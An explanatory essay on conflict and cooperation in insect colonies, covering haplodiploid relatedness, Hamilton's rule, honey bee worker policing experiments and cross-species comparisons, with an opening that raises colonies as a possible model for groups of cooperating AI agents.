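# Insect colonies, partial conflict and groups of cooperating AI agents

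## Why members of an insect colony agree on most things but not all

Many species of ants, bees and wasps live in colonies, family groups in which one or a few females lay most of the eggs while the others build, forage and nurse. Biologists have compared these colonies with single bodies for more than a century. The comparison is also relevant to groups of AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that take actions towards a goal. People now set several agents to work on one job, and the agents' objectives may partly differ. Is such a group better modelled as a body, whose cells are nearly identical genetically, or as an insect colony, whose members differ genetically?

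An *agent collective* is a group of AI agents working on connected tasks. The agents may be copies of one model or different models, and their objectives need not match. Whether an insect colony is a good model for an agent collective depends on how colonies work, especially on what their members share and where they differ.

### The colony and its members

A typical colony has a queen and workers, who are her daughters. At certain times of year it also has males and young queens, which leave to mate. The queen mates early in her adult life and stores the sperm. The workers do everything else. A honey bee colony may hold 50,000 females, according to the University of Sussex lecture notes *Female Rearing Conflict, Synthesis & Evolution of Extreme Altruism*.

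Members of an insect colony can coordinate very closely. Strassmann and Queller (2007), in *Insect Societies as Divided Organisms*, describe how honey bees match their foraging to the supply of nectar. The bees do this through behavior that would not benefit a solitary bee. A forager that returns from a rich patch of flowers dances more vigorously, which recruits more followers to the patch. If the colony is short of nectar, the bees that process it crowd near the entrance and unload her quickly, which prompts her to dance even harder. If too much nectar is coming in, she waits a long time to unload, then performs a different dance that recruits other workers to process it.

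Yet workers have not given up reproduction altogether. In most species they cannot mate but still have ovaries. Among 90 species whose workers have functional ovaries, workers in 69 produce some males even in *queenright* colonies, those with a living, laying queen, according to *Origin, behaviour, and genetics of reproductive workers in an invasive ant*. That count does not distinguish species where workers seldom produce males from those where they often do. Some workers can also mate. *Unexpected worker mating and colony-founding in a superorganism* reports workers that mated and founded colonies, and Bourke (2023) points out in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that workers of bumblebees and many social wasps retain the organ that stores sperm.

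### How a worker is related to the brood

An unmated worker can have sons but, in most species, no daughters, because of how these insects determine sex. Fertilised eggs become females, with one set of chromosomes from each parent. Unfertilised eggs become males, which have a single set from the mother and no father. This system, called *haplodiploidy*, makes a worker's relatedness to her family members unusual.

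Relatedness measures how much more two individuals share genes than the population average, so a random stranger scores zero. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* (Olejarz, Allen and colleagues, 2015) works out a worker's relatedness by picking one of her genes at random and calculating the probability that a given relative carries the same copy by descent. Half of a worker's genes come from her father and half from her mother.

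A gene in a worker has a 3/4 chance of also being in her full sister. Their father had only one set of chromosomes and put all of it into every sperm, so a gene the worker got from him is certain to be in her sister too. A gene from their mother, who had two sets, has a 1/2 chance of being there. Half of the worker's genes come from each parent, so the overall chance is the average of 1 and 1/2. For a half sister with the same mother but a different father, the chance is 1/4, because the paternal half contributes nothing.

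A worker's son receives a random half of her genes, so he carries any given one with probability 1/2. Her brother has no father, so he can carry only the half of her genes that came from her mother, and he has an even chance of carrying each of those. His probability is therefore 1/4. A full sister carries a given gene of the worker's with probability 3/4 and passes it to her son half the time, which makes 3/8 for that nephew. A half sister carries it with probability 1/4, so the figure for her son is 1/8.

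| Relative of a worker | Calculation | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| Full sister | (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) | 3/4 |
| Half sister, different father | (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 1/2) | 1/4 |
| Own son | half her genes | 1/2 |
| Brother | (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × 1/2) | 1/4 |
| Full sister's son | 3/4 × 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Half sister's son | 1/4 × 1/2 | 1/8 |

These figures assume that the queen and her mates are unrelated, and they include a weighting for sex. In *Kin value*, Ratnieks starts with a statistical measure of how well one individual's genes predict another's. By this measure a son scores 1, because all his genes come from his mother, and a brother scores 1/2. Ratnieks then halves the values for males, because a male's genes count for less in the long run.

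Where queens lay all the male eggs, genes now in females will supply two-thirds of the future population's genes, twice the share supplied by genes now in males. If we mark all the genes in today's females and none in today's males, we can follow the marked share through later generations. Males get all their genes from their mothers, and females get half from each parent, so the marked share among females goes from 1 to 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8 in successive generations and settles at two-thirds. Where workers lay all the male eggs, the ratio is one to one, so how much a sister counts relative to a brother varies somewhat between species. Comparing a son with a brother is safer because both are male and the same factor applies to each.

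The number of fathers matters more. If *k* males father equal shares of a queen's daughters, two daughters have the same father with probability 1/*k*, and their average relatedness is (2 + *k*)/(4*k*). This is 3/4 for one father, 1/2 for two and 0.3 for ten. A daughter's relatedness to her brothers is 1/4 regardless of the number of fathers.

### When selection favours helping

Why should a female raise her mother's young at all? The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard answer in 1964. A gene can spread through its bearer's offspring, and it can also spread through other relatives that carry copies of it. An individual's *inclusive fitness* is its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on others' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's rule follows: selection favours help when

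*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost, the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the benefit, the number of extra young that survive because of the help, and *r* is relatedness. One detail needs care. A helper's own offspring carry only half her genes, so Bourke puts a relatedness on each side and compares *b* times relatedness to siblings with *c* times relatedness to offspring. The short form is equivalent if *r* is the ratio of the two.

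Suppose a young female could either leave and raise four offspring, or stay and help her mother raise six extra young, three of each sex. Four offspring at a relatedness of 1/2 are worth 2, while three full sisters at 3/4 and three brothers at 1/4 are worth 3, so selection favours staying. (In the short form, siblings and offspring both average 1/2, so *r* is 1, and 6 > 4.) If all the sisters were half sisters, at 1/4, the six young would be worth only 1.5, and the female would do better to leave unless her help yielded more than eight extra young.

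A worker that has stayed in the colony still has a smaller choice to make: whether to replace one of the queen's male eggs with her own. Her relatedness to a son is 1/2 and to a brother 1/4, so the replacement gains her 1/4, the value of one brother. She loses that gain if the time she spends laying means the colony raises one fewer brother, besides the one her son replaces. The same worker can thus have good evolutionary reason both to forage for her mother's brood and to lay an egg of her own.

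The high relatedness between full sisters does not explain worker altruism in general, though it once seemed to be the whole explanation. A female would pass on more genes through a sister than through a daughter, but brothers cancel this advantage. With equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to siblings is 1/2, the same as to offspring. Strassmann and Queller add that most haplodiploid species never became social, while termites, which have two sets of chromosomes in both sexes, did.

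So the work is worthwhile only if *b* is larger than *c*. Strassmann and Queller describe two ways it could have been worthwhile even before workers became specialised. One is a kind of life insurance. If a lone mother dies while foraging, all her dependent young die too, but a daughter at the nest can finish raising them. Experiments on a tropical wasp confirmed that surviving nestmates save a dead female's investment in her young. The other is the defence of a safe site with food inside it, such as a termite gallery in wood, where a daughter that stays avoids the danger of moving.

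Relatedness also seems to shift behaviour in the direction the rule predicts. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared wasps and bees in colonies that had lost their queens, where the queen could no longer stop workers from laying eggs. Strassmann and Queller report that even in these colonies no more than 40% of workers laid eggs, and that fewer did so in species with higher relatedness. Relatedness accounted for 62% of the variation between species in the proportion of workers that kept helping. Species differ in other ways too, so this is strong support for the rule but not proof.

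Researchers agree on the relatedness values but dispute what else a model needs to predict which kinds of worker evolve. Olejarz and colleagues modelled the spread of a gene variant that makes workers sterile, in the case where the queen's sons replace the workers' sons. When the queen mates once, the variant acts only in workers with two copies, and workers initially lay all the males, the variant can invade only if colonies with half their workers sterile produce over a fifth more young than ordinary ones. The required gain is smaller if the queen initially lays a larger share of the males. The team also found that sterile workers could evolve readily under queens with several mates, contrary to the usual view that single mating favours sterility. Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, reworked the analysis with variants of intermediate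 effect and defended the usual view.

### Interests and conflicts

Biologists write that a worker "prefers" sons to brothers, or that it is in her "interest" to lay eggs. Here, an insect's interest is the outcome that would most increase its inclusive fitness, and so the one selection would favour if that insect's genes controlled the result. These terms imply nothing about what the insect wants or knows. Strassmann and Queller likewise treat "purpose" as a metaphor, like "natural selection", which has no selector.

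On this definition, a body starts out without conflict. Its cells all descend from a single cell, so their relatedness is 1, meaning they are genetically identical. A muscle cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg or sperm cell that does carries the same genes, so their interests don't conflict. Bourke therefore regards a body's balance between survival and reproduction as a trade-off rather than a conflict. Over many cell divisions, mutations make some cells genetically different, and some of these mutations cause cancer.

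Whether members of a family have the same interests depends on the decision. In a colony whose queen mated once, Bourke finds no disagreement over whether a daughter should stay and help, because every daughter is related by an average of 1/2 to both her siblings and her own offspring. Interests differ when a larva could grow into either a queen or a worker. If she becomes a queen, she has offspring of her own, related to her by 1/2. If she becomes a worker, a sister becomes a queen in her place, and that sister's offspring are related to her by only 3/8. The adult workers are equally related to all the larvae, so they have no such stake in which one becomes a queen.

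Members of a family can agree that the work should go on but disagree about whose young it should benefit. For example, a worker who could mate and replace her mother would exchange siblings for offspring at no genetic loss. But her mother would get grandchildren, related to her by 1/4, instead of offspring, related by 1/2, and the other workers would get nieces and nephews instead of siblings.

Differences of this kind amount to *potential conflict*: members' genetic interests favour different outcomes, whether or not anyone acts on them. *Actual conflict* is what the members do about it, for example by fighting, eating eggs or killing a queen. Ratnieks, Foster and Wenseleers (2006), in *Conflict resolutions in insect societies*, divide the reproductive disputes into five areas, which include these:

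- **Who lays the male eggs.** A worker gains more from her own sons (1/2) than from the queen's (1/4), while the queen gains more from her sons (1/2) than from her grandsons (1/4).
- **Who becomes a queen.** A female larva often gains most by developing into a queen, though the colony needs few queens and many workers.
- **How many males are raised.** A queen is equally related to sons and daughters and gains most from equal investment in the two sexes, whereas workers with a single father are three times as related to sisters as to brothers and gain most from investing three times as much in young queens as in males.

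In a termite family with one pair of parents, each termite is related by 1/2 to its siblings and offspring, whatever their sex. *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?* notes that conflicts between queens and workers over male production and the sex ratio are absent there. This would be expected if the unequal values in the table cause those conflicts in ants, bees and wasps.

A large potential conflict can produce very little actual conflict. When a honey bee colony raises new queens, each worker would gain by favouring her full sisters (relatedness 3/4) over her half sisters (relatedness 1/4). Studies have found this favouritism weak or absent, most likely because workers have no good information about which larvae are their full sisters, according to the University of Sussex notes. In other cases, an individual would gain from a different outcome but lacks the power to bring it about.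 For example, a honey bee larva cannot become a queen on a worker's ration of food, and the adults control the food.

Notes from the University of Sussex divide the processes that limit conflict into kinship, constraint and coercion. Coercion includes worker policing, in which workers eat the eggs that other workers lay or attack the layers. Honey bees combine policing with control over the larvae's food, and the notes give them as the outstanding example of a colony that has little open conflict even though its members are a family rather than clones.

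## Honey bees: workers that remove each other's eggs

In a colony with a queen, honey bee workers produce almost none of the males, even though a worker is more closely related to a son than to a brother. Ratnieks describes in *Male Production* how P. Kirk Visscher measured the workers' share in 1989. Visscher used queens that had two copies of a recessive gene for a pale body and had mated only with males carrying the normal version. All the sons of such a queen are pale. Her daughters carry one copy of each version, so half of their sons have the normal, darker colour. Any dark male in the colony must therefore be a worker's son. After screening thousands of males, Visscher estimated that about one in a thousand was a worker's son.

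Workers might refrain from laying eggs because it takes them away from useful work. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, considers this loss probably too small, compared with the value of a son, to explain such a low figure. Ratnieks had proposed another explanation in 1988, that workers prevent each other from reproducing. Whether this policing benefits the workers depends on how many males the queen mated with.

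### Why a worker gains by removing another worker's egg

If a worker eats a male egg that another worker has laid, the queen can lay a male egg in the empty cell. The colony then raises the egg-eating worker's brother instead of her nephew. Her relatedness to the brother is 1/4. Her relatedness to the nephew depends on whether his mother is her full or half sister.

If *k* males father equal shares of the queen's daughters, the average relatedness between workers is (2 + *k*)/(4*k*), which is the same as 1/4 + 1/(2*k*). A son inherits half of his mother's genes, so a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is half of this:

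1/8 + 1/(4*k*)

Relatedness alone favors eating the egg when the worker's average relatedness to it is less than 1/4. This requires 1/(4*k*) to be less than 1/8, so *k* must exceed 2.

| Effective mating number (*k*) | Own son | Another worker's son, on average | Queen's son | Gain from replacing another worker's son with a queen's son |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
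| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

A worker's relatedness to her own son is 1/2 for any *k*, so she would always gain most from raising him. With ten fathers, she gains 0.25 by replacing a brother with a son, and 0.10 by replacing another worker's son with a brother. Selection therefore favours workers that both lay eggs and eat other workers' eggs. However, each layer is outnumbered by the thousands of other workers that would gain by removing her egg.

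Ratnieks points out that a queen in a large colony could not police the workers alone. A bumblebee queen can attack laying workers or eat their eggs because her nest is small, but a honey bee queen has up to 50,000 workers to watch. When workers police each other, the number of potential police grows with the number of potential layers.

Honey bees are far above the threshold. Châline (2004), in *Reproductive conflict in the honey bee*, cites genetic studies in which queens had mated with an average of 13.8 males, with an effective number of 12.4. The effective number is lower because some males father more daughters than others. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each male's share of the daughters. A queen whose three mates fathered 80%, 10% and 10% of her daughters would have a *k* of only about 1.5, and her workers would still be more closely related to each other's sons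 than to their brothers. At a *k* of 12.4, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is about 0.145, close to the minimum of 1/8.

The calculation uses an average because it assumes that a worker cannot tell whose egg she has found. A worker who could tell would spare the eggs of full sisters, whose sons are worth 3/8 to her, and eat those of half sisters, whose sons are worth 1/8. This would help the layers very little, because with ten fathers, nine-tenths of the other workers are a layer's half sisters and would still gain by eating her egg.

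Relatedness may not be the only reason workers police each other. If laying workers make the colony less productive, selection can favor policing even when *k* is 2 or less, but this effect is easier to test in wasps than in honey bees.

### The egg-transfer experiment

Ratnieks and Visscher published a test of the idea in 1989, and chose the honey bee because its queens mate with so many males. They took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one, where workers lay freely. In the procedure Ratnieks describes, the experimenter lifts eggs out of their cells with forceps and puts both kinds into neighbouring drone cells, the larger cells in which the bees raise males. The comb then goes into another colony, the "discriminator", between two frames of brood. It sits above a queen excluder, a grid that workers can pass through but the larger queen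 cannot. The experimenter checks at intervals which eggs remain.

After one hour, many of the worker-laid eggs were gone while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against worker-laid eggs. Citing this experiment, Visscher says that fewer than one worker-laid egg in a hundred survives to develop.

Researchers handled both kinds of egg the same way, so handling alone cannot explain the difference. A preference for the eggs of close relatives cannot explain it either, at least in most tests of this type, because the discriminator colony was usually unrelated to the bees that laid the eggs. The workers must have responded to something that distinguishes queens' eggs from workers' eggs in general.

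The transfers made policing look more wasteful than it is. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that in experiments of this type, workers killed about 98% of the worker-laid eggs but also about 50% of the queen-laid ones. The study also followed queen-laid eggs that nobody had moved. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of those in drone cells and 4.1% of those in the smaller cells for raising workers. Within three days the queen had laid again in 85% of the emptied drone cells and 61% of the emptied worker cells. On these figures, fewer than 2% of cells of either kind lost an egg and were not refilled within three days.

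### How often workers lay in a normal colony

The egg-transfer experiment showed how workers treat eggs that an experimenter gives them, but not whether workers in a normal colony lay eggs. They might have given up laying because of the threat of policing, or they might lay regularly and lose nearly every egg.

In 1993 Ratnieks looked for eggs that workers had laid unprompted. He kept the queens below an excluder and put frames of worker brood and drone comb above it, where any new eggs presumably came from workers. In daily inspections, he found only one egg per 16,000 drone cells. Workers removed 85% of these eggs within a day, and 2% hatched. About one in 10,000 of the workers he dissected had a fully developed egg.

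Visscher saw two possible problems with this arrangement. Workers rear new queens more readily above an excluder than below it, which suggests that the queen's chemical signals may not reach them normally there. Workers might also have carried some of the queen's eggs up through the grid, though this was unlikely.

He therefore studied four full-sized colonies in which the queen and workers could move freely. He chose queens with two copies of an uncommon variant of an enzyme. Their mates mostly carried other variants, so most workers had two different forms of the enzyme. An egg shows only its mother's enzyme type for more than 24 hours after it is laid, so an egg with two forms during that time could not have come from the queen.

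Visscher put drone comb in the middle of the brood nest and collected any eggs that had appeared after two hours during the day or 16 hours overnight. Workers had certainly laid 8 of the 413 eggs from the two-hour collections (1.94%), but only 4 of the 1,549 from the overnight ones (0.26%). The lower overnight share is what one would expect if workers were removing each other's eggs all night. Some workers had the same enzyme type as the queen, and correcting for the eggs they might have laid raises the shares to 2.75% and 0.29%.

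Even two hours is long enough for many eggs to disappear, so Visscher also measured how fast workers remove them. He placed 92 worker-laid eggs in two of the colonies and counted the survivors every 15 minutes. The number fell exponentially at a rate of about 2.6% a minute, which means that half the eggs had gone in less than half an hour. If workers lay at a steady rate over a period *T* and the removal rate is *r*, the share of their eggs still present at the end is

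(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

This is about 31% for two hours and 4% for 16 hours. Dividing the corrected shares by these figures suggests that workers originally laid 9% and 7% of male eggs, respectively. The best fit to both sets of collections is 7.4%, and Visscher could not rule out values between about 4% and 14%.

The estimate of about 7% is somewhat uncertain. It rests on 12 eggs, 7 of them from one colony's two-hour collections, although Visscher found no statistically significant difference between colonies. It also depends on the removal rate, which was faster in some other experiments and slower in others. But the other evidence fits the general picture that workers lay far more than 0.1% of the male eggs and that nearly all of their eggs disappear.

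Removal must slow as the eggs get older. At the initial rate, almost no worker-laid egg would survive three days, yet a few workers' sons do reach adulthood. The difference between worker-laid and queen-laid eggs may fade, or workers may be less selective about older eggs. Once the eggs hatch, workers no longer discriminate between the larvae.

Very few workers lay eggs. Visscher dissected 3,176 workers and found none with a full-sized egg. He estimated that a laying worker produces at most five to ten eggs a day, and that fewer than 0.01% of workers could therefore account for all the worker-laid eggs. That is fewer than four bees in a colony of 40,000.

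Policing helps explain why so few workers try to lay eggs. If workers lay 7% of the male eggs but produce only 0.1% of the adult males, roughly one in 70 of their eggs survives. Without policing, a worker that replaces a brother with a son benefits genetically unless laying the egg makes the colony lose another brother. With policing, she needs about 70 eggs to get one son, so she benefits only if laying all 70 makes the colony lose less than one other brother. Other workers may also attack her, since they are aggressive towards nestmates whose ovaries are developing.

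The immediate reason most workers don't lay eggs, Châline explains, is that pheromones from the queen and the brood prevent them from activating their ovaries. Biologists have often interpreted this as the queen suppressing workers against their own interests. Others regard the pheromones as an honest signal that the queen is fertile. On that view, a worker that responds by not laying avoids wasting effort on eggs that her nestmates would eat.

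Restraint and policing together have not ended the conflict. Visscher calls this a stalemate, in which a few workers keep laying eggs and others keep removing them.

### How workers tell the eggs apart

Most researchers have looked for a chemical mark that a queen puts on her eggs and workers cannot copy. The main candidate is the secretion of the queen's Dufour's gland, which lies near the sting. *Ant Queen Egg-Marking Signals* (2009) reports that this secretion, or perhaps only the compounds in it called esters, may help mark the eggs. Queen-laid and worker-laid eggs also carry different mixtures of hydrocarbons, but these differences seem to matter little for policing. As of 2009, an extensive search had not conclusively identified the mark. Châline's group published some of its work from this search in a journal devoted to negative results.

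It is also unclear what would keep such a mark reliable. A worker that could put it on her own eggs would have a large advantage, so the mark would stay reliable only if workers could not make it or if making it reduced their fitness.

### Are worker-laid eggs simply worse?

Pirk, Neumann and colleagues (2004), in *Egg viability and worker policing in honey bees*, questioned whether workers need to recognise a queen's mark. They placed combs of eggs inside the brood nests of strong colonies, in wire-mesh pockets that kept bees out. Of the queen-laid eggs, 81.0% hatched, compared with 22.8% of the worker-laid eggs. Pirk and colleagues argued that workers could remove worker-laid eggs efficiently just by telling dead eggs from live ones. This removal would then be a form of hygiene, and workers would have few sons because their eggs are less viable, rather than because of policing.

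Beekman and Oldroyd replied in 2005. According to Bienefeld (2009), *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee*, they killed eggs with carbon dioxide and found that workers removed the dead eggs no faster than untreated eggs, most of which were alive. This is strong evidence that workers do not identify worker-laid eggs by checking whether they are dead. The hatching rates from 2004 also fit the hygiene explanation poorly. If workers removed only dead eggs, about a fifth of the worker-laid eggs should survive, but workers in the transfer experiments removed about 98% of them. Moving eggs with forceps lowers their hatching rate, which may explain part of the gap.

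Worker-laid eggs could be less viable than queen-laid eggs even if workers do not use viability as a cue for removing them. Earlier studies had conflicting results. Two found that worker-laid eggs hatched less often, Ratnieks and Visscher found no difference in 1989, and Beekman and Oldroyd found that queen-laid eggs hatched slightly less often.

Humidity may explain some of the disagreement. Bienefeld's team split each of three colonies into a half with a queen and a half without one, then incubated eggs from both halves at about 30%, 75% and 99% relative humidity. Among eggs left in their original comb, worker-laid eggs hatched less often than queen-laid eggs at 30%, but hatching rates did not differ significantly at 75% or 99%. The eggs in the 1989 experiment sat near wet cotton, in almost saturated air, while those in one of the studies that found worker-laid eggs inferior were kept at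 50%.

Humidity between the combs at the centre of a brood nest is most often around 40%, which would favour the low hatching rate that Pirk and colleagues found. But drone cells usually lie towards the edge of the nest, where the air is slightly damper, and workers sometimes leave drops of water on the walls of cells that contain eggs. Another study, using a method similar to the mesh pockets, found that 60% of worker-laid eggs hatched. Bienefeld considers it unsettled how well worker-laid eggs hatch under natural conditions. The worker-laid eggs in his team's experiments came from queenless colonies, and eggs that workers lay in a queen's presence may differ.

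How often worker-laid eggs hatch matters for explaining why policing evolved. Suppose a queen has mated with one male, and a worker can either leave another worker's egg or remove it so that the queen can replace it. With the 2004 hatching rates, the worker-laid egg is worth 0.228 × 3/8, or about 0.09, to the worker, and the queen-laid egg is worth 0.81 × 1/4, or about 0.20. Removing the worker-laid egg would therefore benefit her even though *k* is below 2. If 60% of worker-laid eggs hatched, each would be worth about 0.23, and removal would no longer benefit her. In honey bees, relatedness favours removal even if both kinds of egg hatch equally well, so we cannot tell from the existence of policing in this species how much poor viability contributed to its evolution.

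Workers' behaviour after a queen dies is also hard to explain as hygiene. If the colony fails to rear a replacement, workers begin laying within about three weeks. Châline, Martin and Ratnieks explain in *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)* that policing normally stops at this point and the workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. The batch can number several thousand. Relatedness can explain this change, because the colony no longer has a queen to produce brothers, and raising a nephew is better for a worker than raising no male.

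Châline and colleagues also found a colony in which policing did not stop, even though it no longer benefited anyone. Its workers laid many eggs, and 12.6% of the workers had active ovaries, but they kept removing these eggs and the colony died without producing any males. Workers presumably respond to cues that usually indicate whether a queen is present, and in this colony the response failed to switch off.

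### Anarchistic colonies

In rare colonies, which biologists call *anarchistic*, workers raise many of their own sons even though the queen is alive. A beekeeper can recognise one by the male brood above the queen excluder, where the queen cannot lay. Châline puts their frequency at roughly one colony in 1,000 to 10,000. Fewer than 1% of workers in anarchistic colonies have active ovaries, still far more than the 0.01% in normal colonies.

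To succeed, an anarchistic worker has to activate her ovaries despite the queen's presence and then lay eggs that other workers will leave alone. Whether her ovaries activate depends partly on the colony around her. Anarchistic workers that grew up in normal colonies were less likely to develop active ovaries, while normal workers in anarchistic colonies were more likely to do so.

Anarchistic workers' eggs are also different. When researchers put eggs from a specially bred anarchistic line into normal colonies, workers removed them more slowly during the first 24 hours than they removed ordinary worker-laid eggs. Anarchistic workers might be imitating the queen's mark or hiding some sign that a worker laid the egg. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (2020) reports evidence for imitation. Anarchistic workers make more of one of the queen's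 pheromones, and their eggs carry high levels of esters like those from a queen's Dufour's gland. The esters presumably help the eggs escape removal, which would fit the idea that they are part of the mark, but this association does not prove it. Workers of the Cape honey bee, a southern African subspecies, also imitate queens' secretions.

Châline notes that the bred anarchistic colonies may also be less efficient at removing eggs in general, so an egg laid there could be more likely to survive both because of its own properties and because workers there remove fewer eggs.

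One reason anarchy has not spread is that a worker must both activate her ovaries and lay eggs that escape policing. Different genes probably control these two abilities, and either can be a disadvantage without the other. For instance, a worker that activates her ovaries but lays ordinary eggs will lose almost all of them.

Evasion also harms most of the other workers. In two anarchistic colonies from Australia, the daughters of a single father produced most of the workers' sons. These males are related to the daughters of other fathers by only 1/8, half as much as the queen's sons are. In a British colony that Châline studied, daughters of about half the fathers produced males, and he calculated that the workers as a group lost inclusive fitness as a result. Selection for workers that can detect and remove the disguised eggs becomes stronger as the daughters of more fathers lay them.

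Anarchy can also harm the whole colony. Anarchistic workers do less work, and the colony may raise too many males, which take a lot of resources to produce. Châline thinks this harm probably keeps anarchy rare. In colonies from the bred lines, up to 80% of the brood can be workers' sons. Workers lay male eggs even in the cells the colony needs for raising new workers, so it cannot replace its workforce and soon fails. These lines are also weakened by inbreeding, so anarchy would probably do less harm to a wild colony than their collapse suggests.

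## Wasps and bumblebees: what predicts whether workers police

Honey bee workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's because the queen mates with many males. In many wasps, bumblebees and ants, the queen mates only once, so a worker is more closely related to another worker's son (3/8) than to the queen's (1/4). If relatedness were the only factor, she should leave other workers' eggs in place. Yet workers police in some of these species too. European hornet queens mostly mate once, for example, but workers eat each other's eggs and the queen produces the males.

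### Relatedness and efficiency

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, distinguish two explanations for policing. The relatedness explanation is that workers police when they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. In a colony with one queen, this requires her effective mating number to exceed 2, as the honey bee calculation showed. The efficiency explanation is that policing evolves because laying workers do less for the colony, so the other members gain by stopping them regardless of relatedness.

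Egg-laying by workers can greatly reduce a colony's productivity. Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues (2004), in *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies*, cite an ant whose queenless workers spent 15% less time on brood care because they were competing for dominance. In three wasp species, queenless colonies with laying workers produced 50%, 74% and 75% as much as colonies of the same size with a queen. Observers of one of these wasps, the prairie yellowjacket, never saw a laying worker forage. When active, the laying workers were either laying eggs or harassing other workers.

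Losses like these could matter more than relatedness. If the queen has mated once, a worker loses 1/8 in relatedness each time a brother replaces a nephew. An extra sibling is worth 1/2 to her on average, if the colony raises equal numbers of each sex. So she still gains from policing if each egg she removes lets the colony raise more than a quarter of an extra sibling.

Eating a worker's egg does not obviously recover her labour, since she has already missed the work. Attacking her is a more direct way to recover it. In some ants, attacks make a laying worker's ovaries regress, according to Ratnieks and Wenseleers in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*. Egg-eating might instead keep the colony from wasting food on more males than it can raise. It could also help workers bias the sex ratio, because it removes males before the colony has spent much food on them and leaves more for young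 queens.

The two explanations predict workers' sons in different colonies. If relatedness determines who produces the males, workers should produce them where the queen has mated once, and queens should produce them where queens mate with several males. If efficiency does, the workers' share should depend on how much their laying harms the colony, regardless of how many males the queen has mated with. Both explanations could be partly true. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016), which models the spread of policing mutations, still described the precise conditions under which policing evolves as unclear.

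### Two comparisons of species

Hammond and Keller tested these predictions on 16 ant, 20 bee and 14 wasp species. They used only genetic data on the parentage of males, from colonies that had a queen and workers with ovaries. For each species they calculated how much more closely workers were related to workers' sons than to queens' sons. In colonies with one queen, this difference is (2*r* − 1)/4, where *r* is the relatedness among workers.

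Closely related species often share traits because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so treating each species as separate evidence would be misleading. Hammond and Keller instead compared neighbouring branches of the evolutionary tree to see whether changes in relatedness went with changes in the workers' share of males. They found no significant association, and the slight trend ran against the relatedness explanation (*p* = 0.13, or 0.18 with variation within species included).

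Hammond and Keller also found that workers' sons were rare in almost every species. In 43 of the 50 species, workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to queens' sons, but in 30 of those 43, workers produced less than a tenth of the males. Hammond and Keller concluded that species probably differed mainly because worker reproduction harms some colonies more than others. They did not measure that harm across species, so their evidence for the efficiency explanation is mainly that the rival prediction failed.

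Wenseleers and Ratnieks reached the opposite conclusion in 2006 with data on 109 species. *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006), a news item on the study, quotes their view that the textbooks did not need rewriting. According to Ratnieks's summary, workers' sons made up an average of 14% of males in 75 species whose workers were more closely related to workers' sons than to queens' sons. In 15 species where the reverse was true, they made up only 0.14%. Among species with behavioural data, workers policed in all 7 where relatedness favoured it, but in only 7 of the 34 others. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for shared ancestry.

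The studies probably disagree partly because Hammond and Keller had few informative species. Relatedness favoured policing in at most seven of their species, less than half as many as in the later study. When they sorted species into two groups by which males the workers were more closely related to, adjusting for ancestry left only three independent comparisons. Their main analyses had a better than 75% chance of detecting a large effect, but could easily have missed a medium one.

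The share of males that are workers' sons also doesn't show who removed the eggs. A queen gains by eating workers' eggs no matter how many times she has mated. Wenseleers and Ratnieks found queens policing in about nine-tenths of the species where relatedness gave workers no reason to police, and in none of the four species with data where relatedness did give them a reason. So in a species with a once-mated queen, workers' sons may be rare because the queen eats the eggs, which is consistent with the relatedness explanation. If queens lose control of larger colonies, the workers' share of males should rise with colony size. Hammond and Keller found that it did not, and so doubted that queens' control was a general explanation.

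The 2006 comparison has a weakness. Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011), in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*, point out that groups of species with different mating habits may differ in many other ways, and adjusting for ancestry does not remove all of these differences. Researchers had also looked for policing first in species with multiply mated queens, where the theory predicted it.

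Still, the larger comparison is the stronger evidence on whether relatedness matters, because it has more of the informative species and includes direct observations of policing. Efficiency could still explain much of the pattern, since workers policed in seven species where policing brought no relatedness advantage, and queens produce most of the males even where relatedness favours workers' sons.

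### How many workers should lay

A low share of males that are workers' sons can mean that workers lay many eggs and lose them, or that few workers lay. The 2004 model by Wenseleers and colleagues deals with the second possibility, giving the proportion of workers that should lay at equilibrium, where a worker would do equally well by laying or working.

Take a large colony with a queen and no policing, in which *e* workers lay and *w* workers do not. Between them the layers produce nearly all the males, so males count as much as females in the long run and a son is worth 1 to his mother instead of 1/2. A nephew and a sister are each worth *r*, the average relatedness among workers. If one more worker lays, her sons replace about 1/*e* of the colony's males, most of whom would have been her nephews. She gains (1 − *r*)/*e*. But the colony loses 1/*w* of its labour and raises that much less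 brood of both sexes, which costs her 2*r*/*w*. The gain and the cost balance when the proportion of workers laying is

(1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

For a queen with ten mates, relatedness (*r*) is 0.3 and the predicted proportion of workers that lay is 0.7/1.3, or 54%. It is 33% for two mates and 14% for one. Higher relatedness reduces laying, but even full sisters should lay far more often than honey bee workers do.

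This version assumes that the colony's output falls in proportion to the number of layers. In the general model, output is proportional to (1 − *z*)<sup>*c*</sup>, where *z* is the proportion of workers that lay and *c* sets how steeply output falls. The equilibrium proportion is then (1 − *r*)/(1 + (2*c* − 1)*r*). If the queen has ten mates, raising *c* from 1 to 2 lowers it from 54% to 37%.

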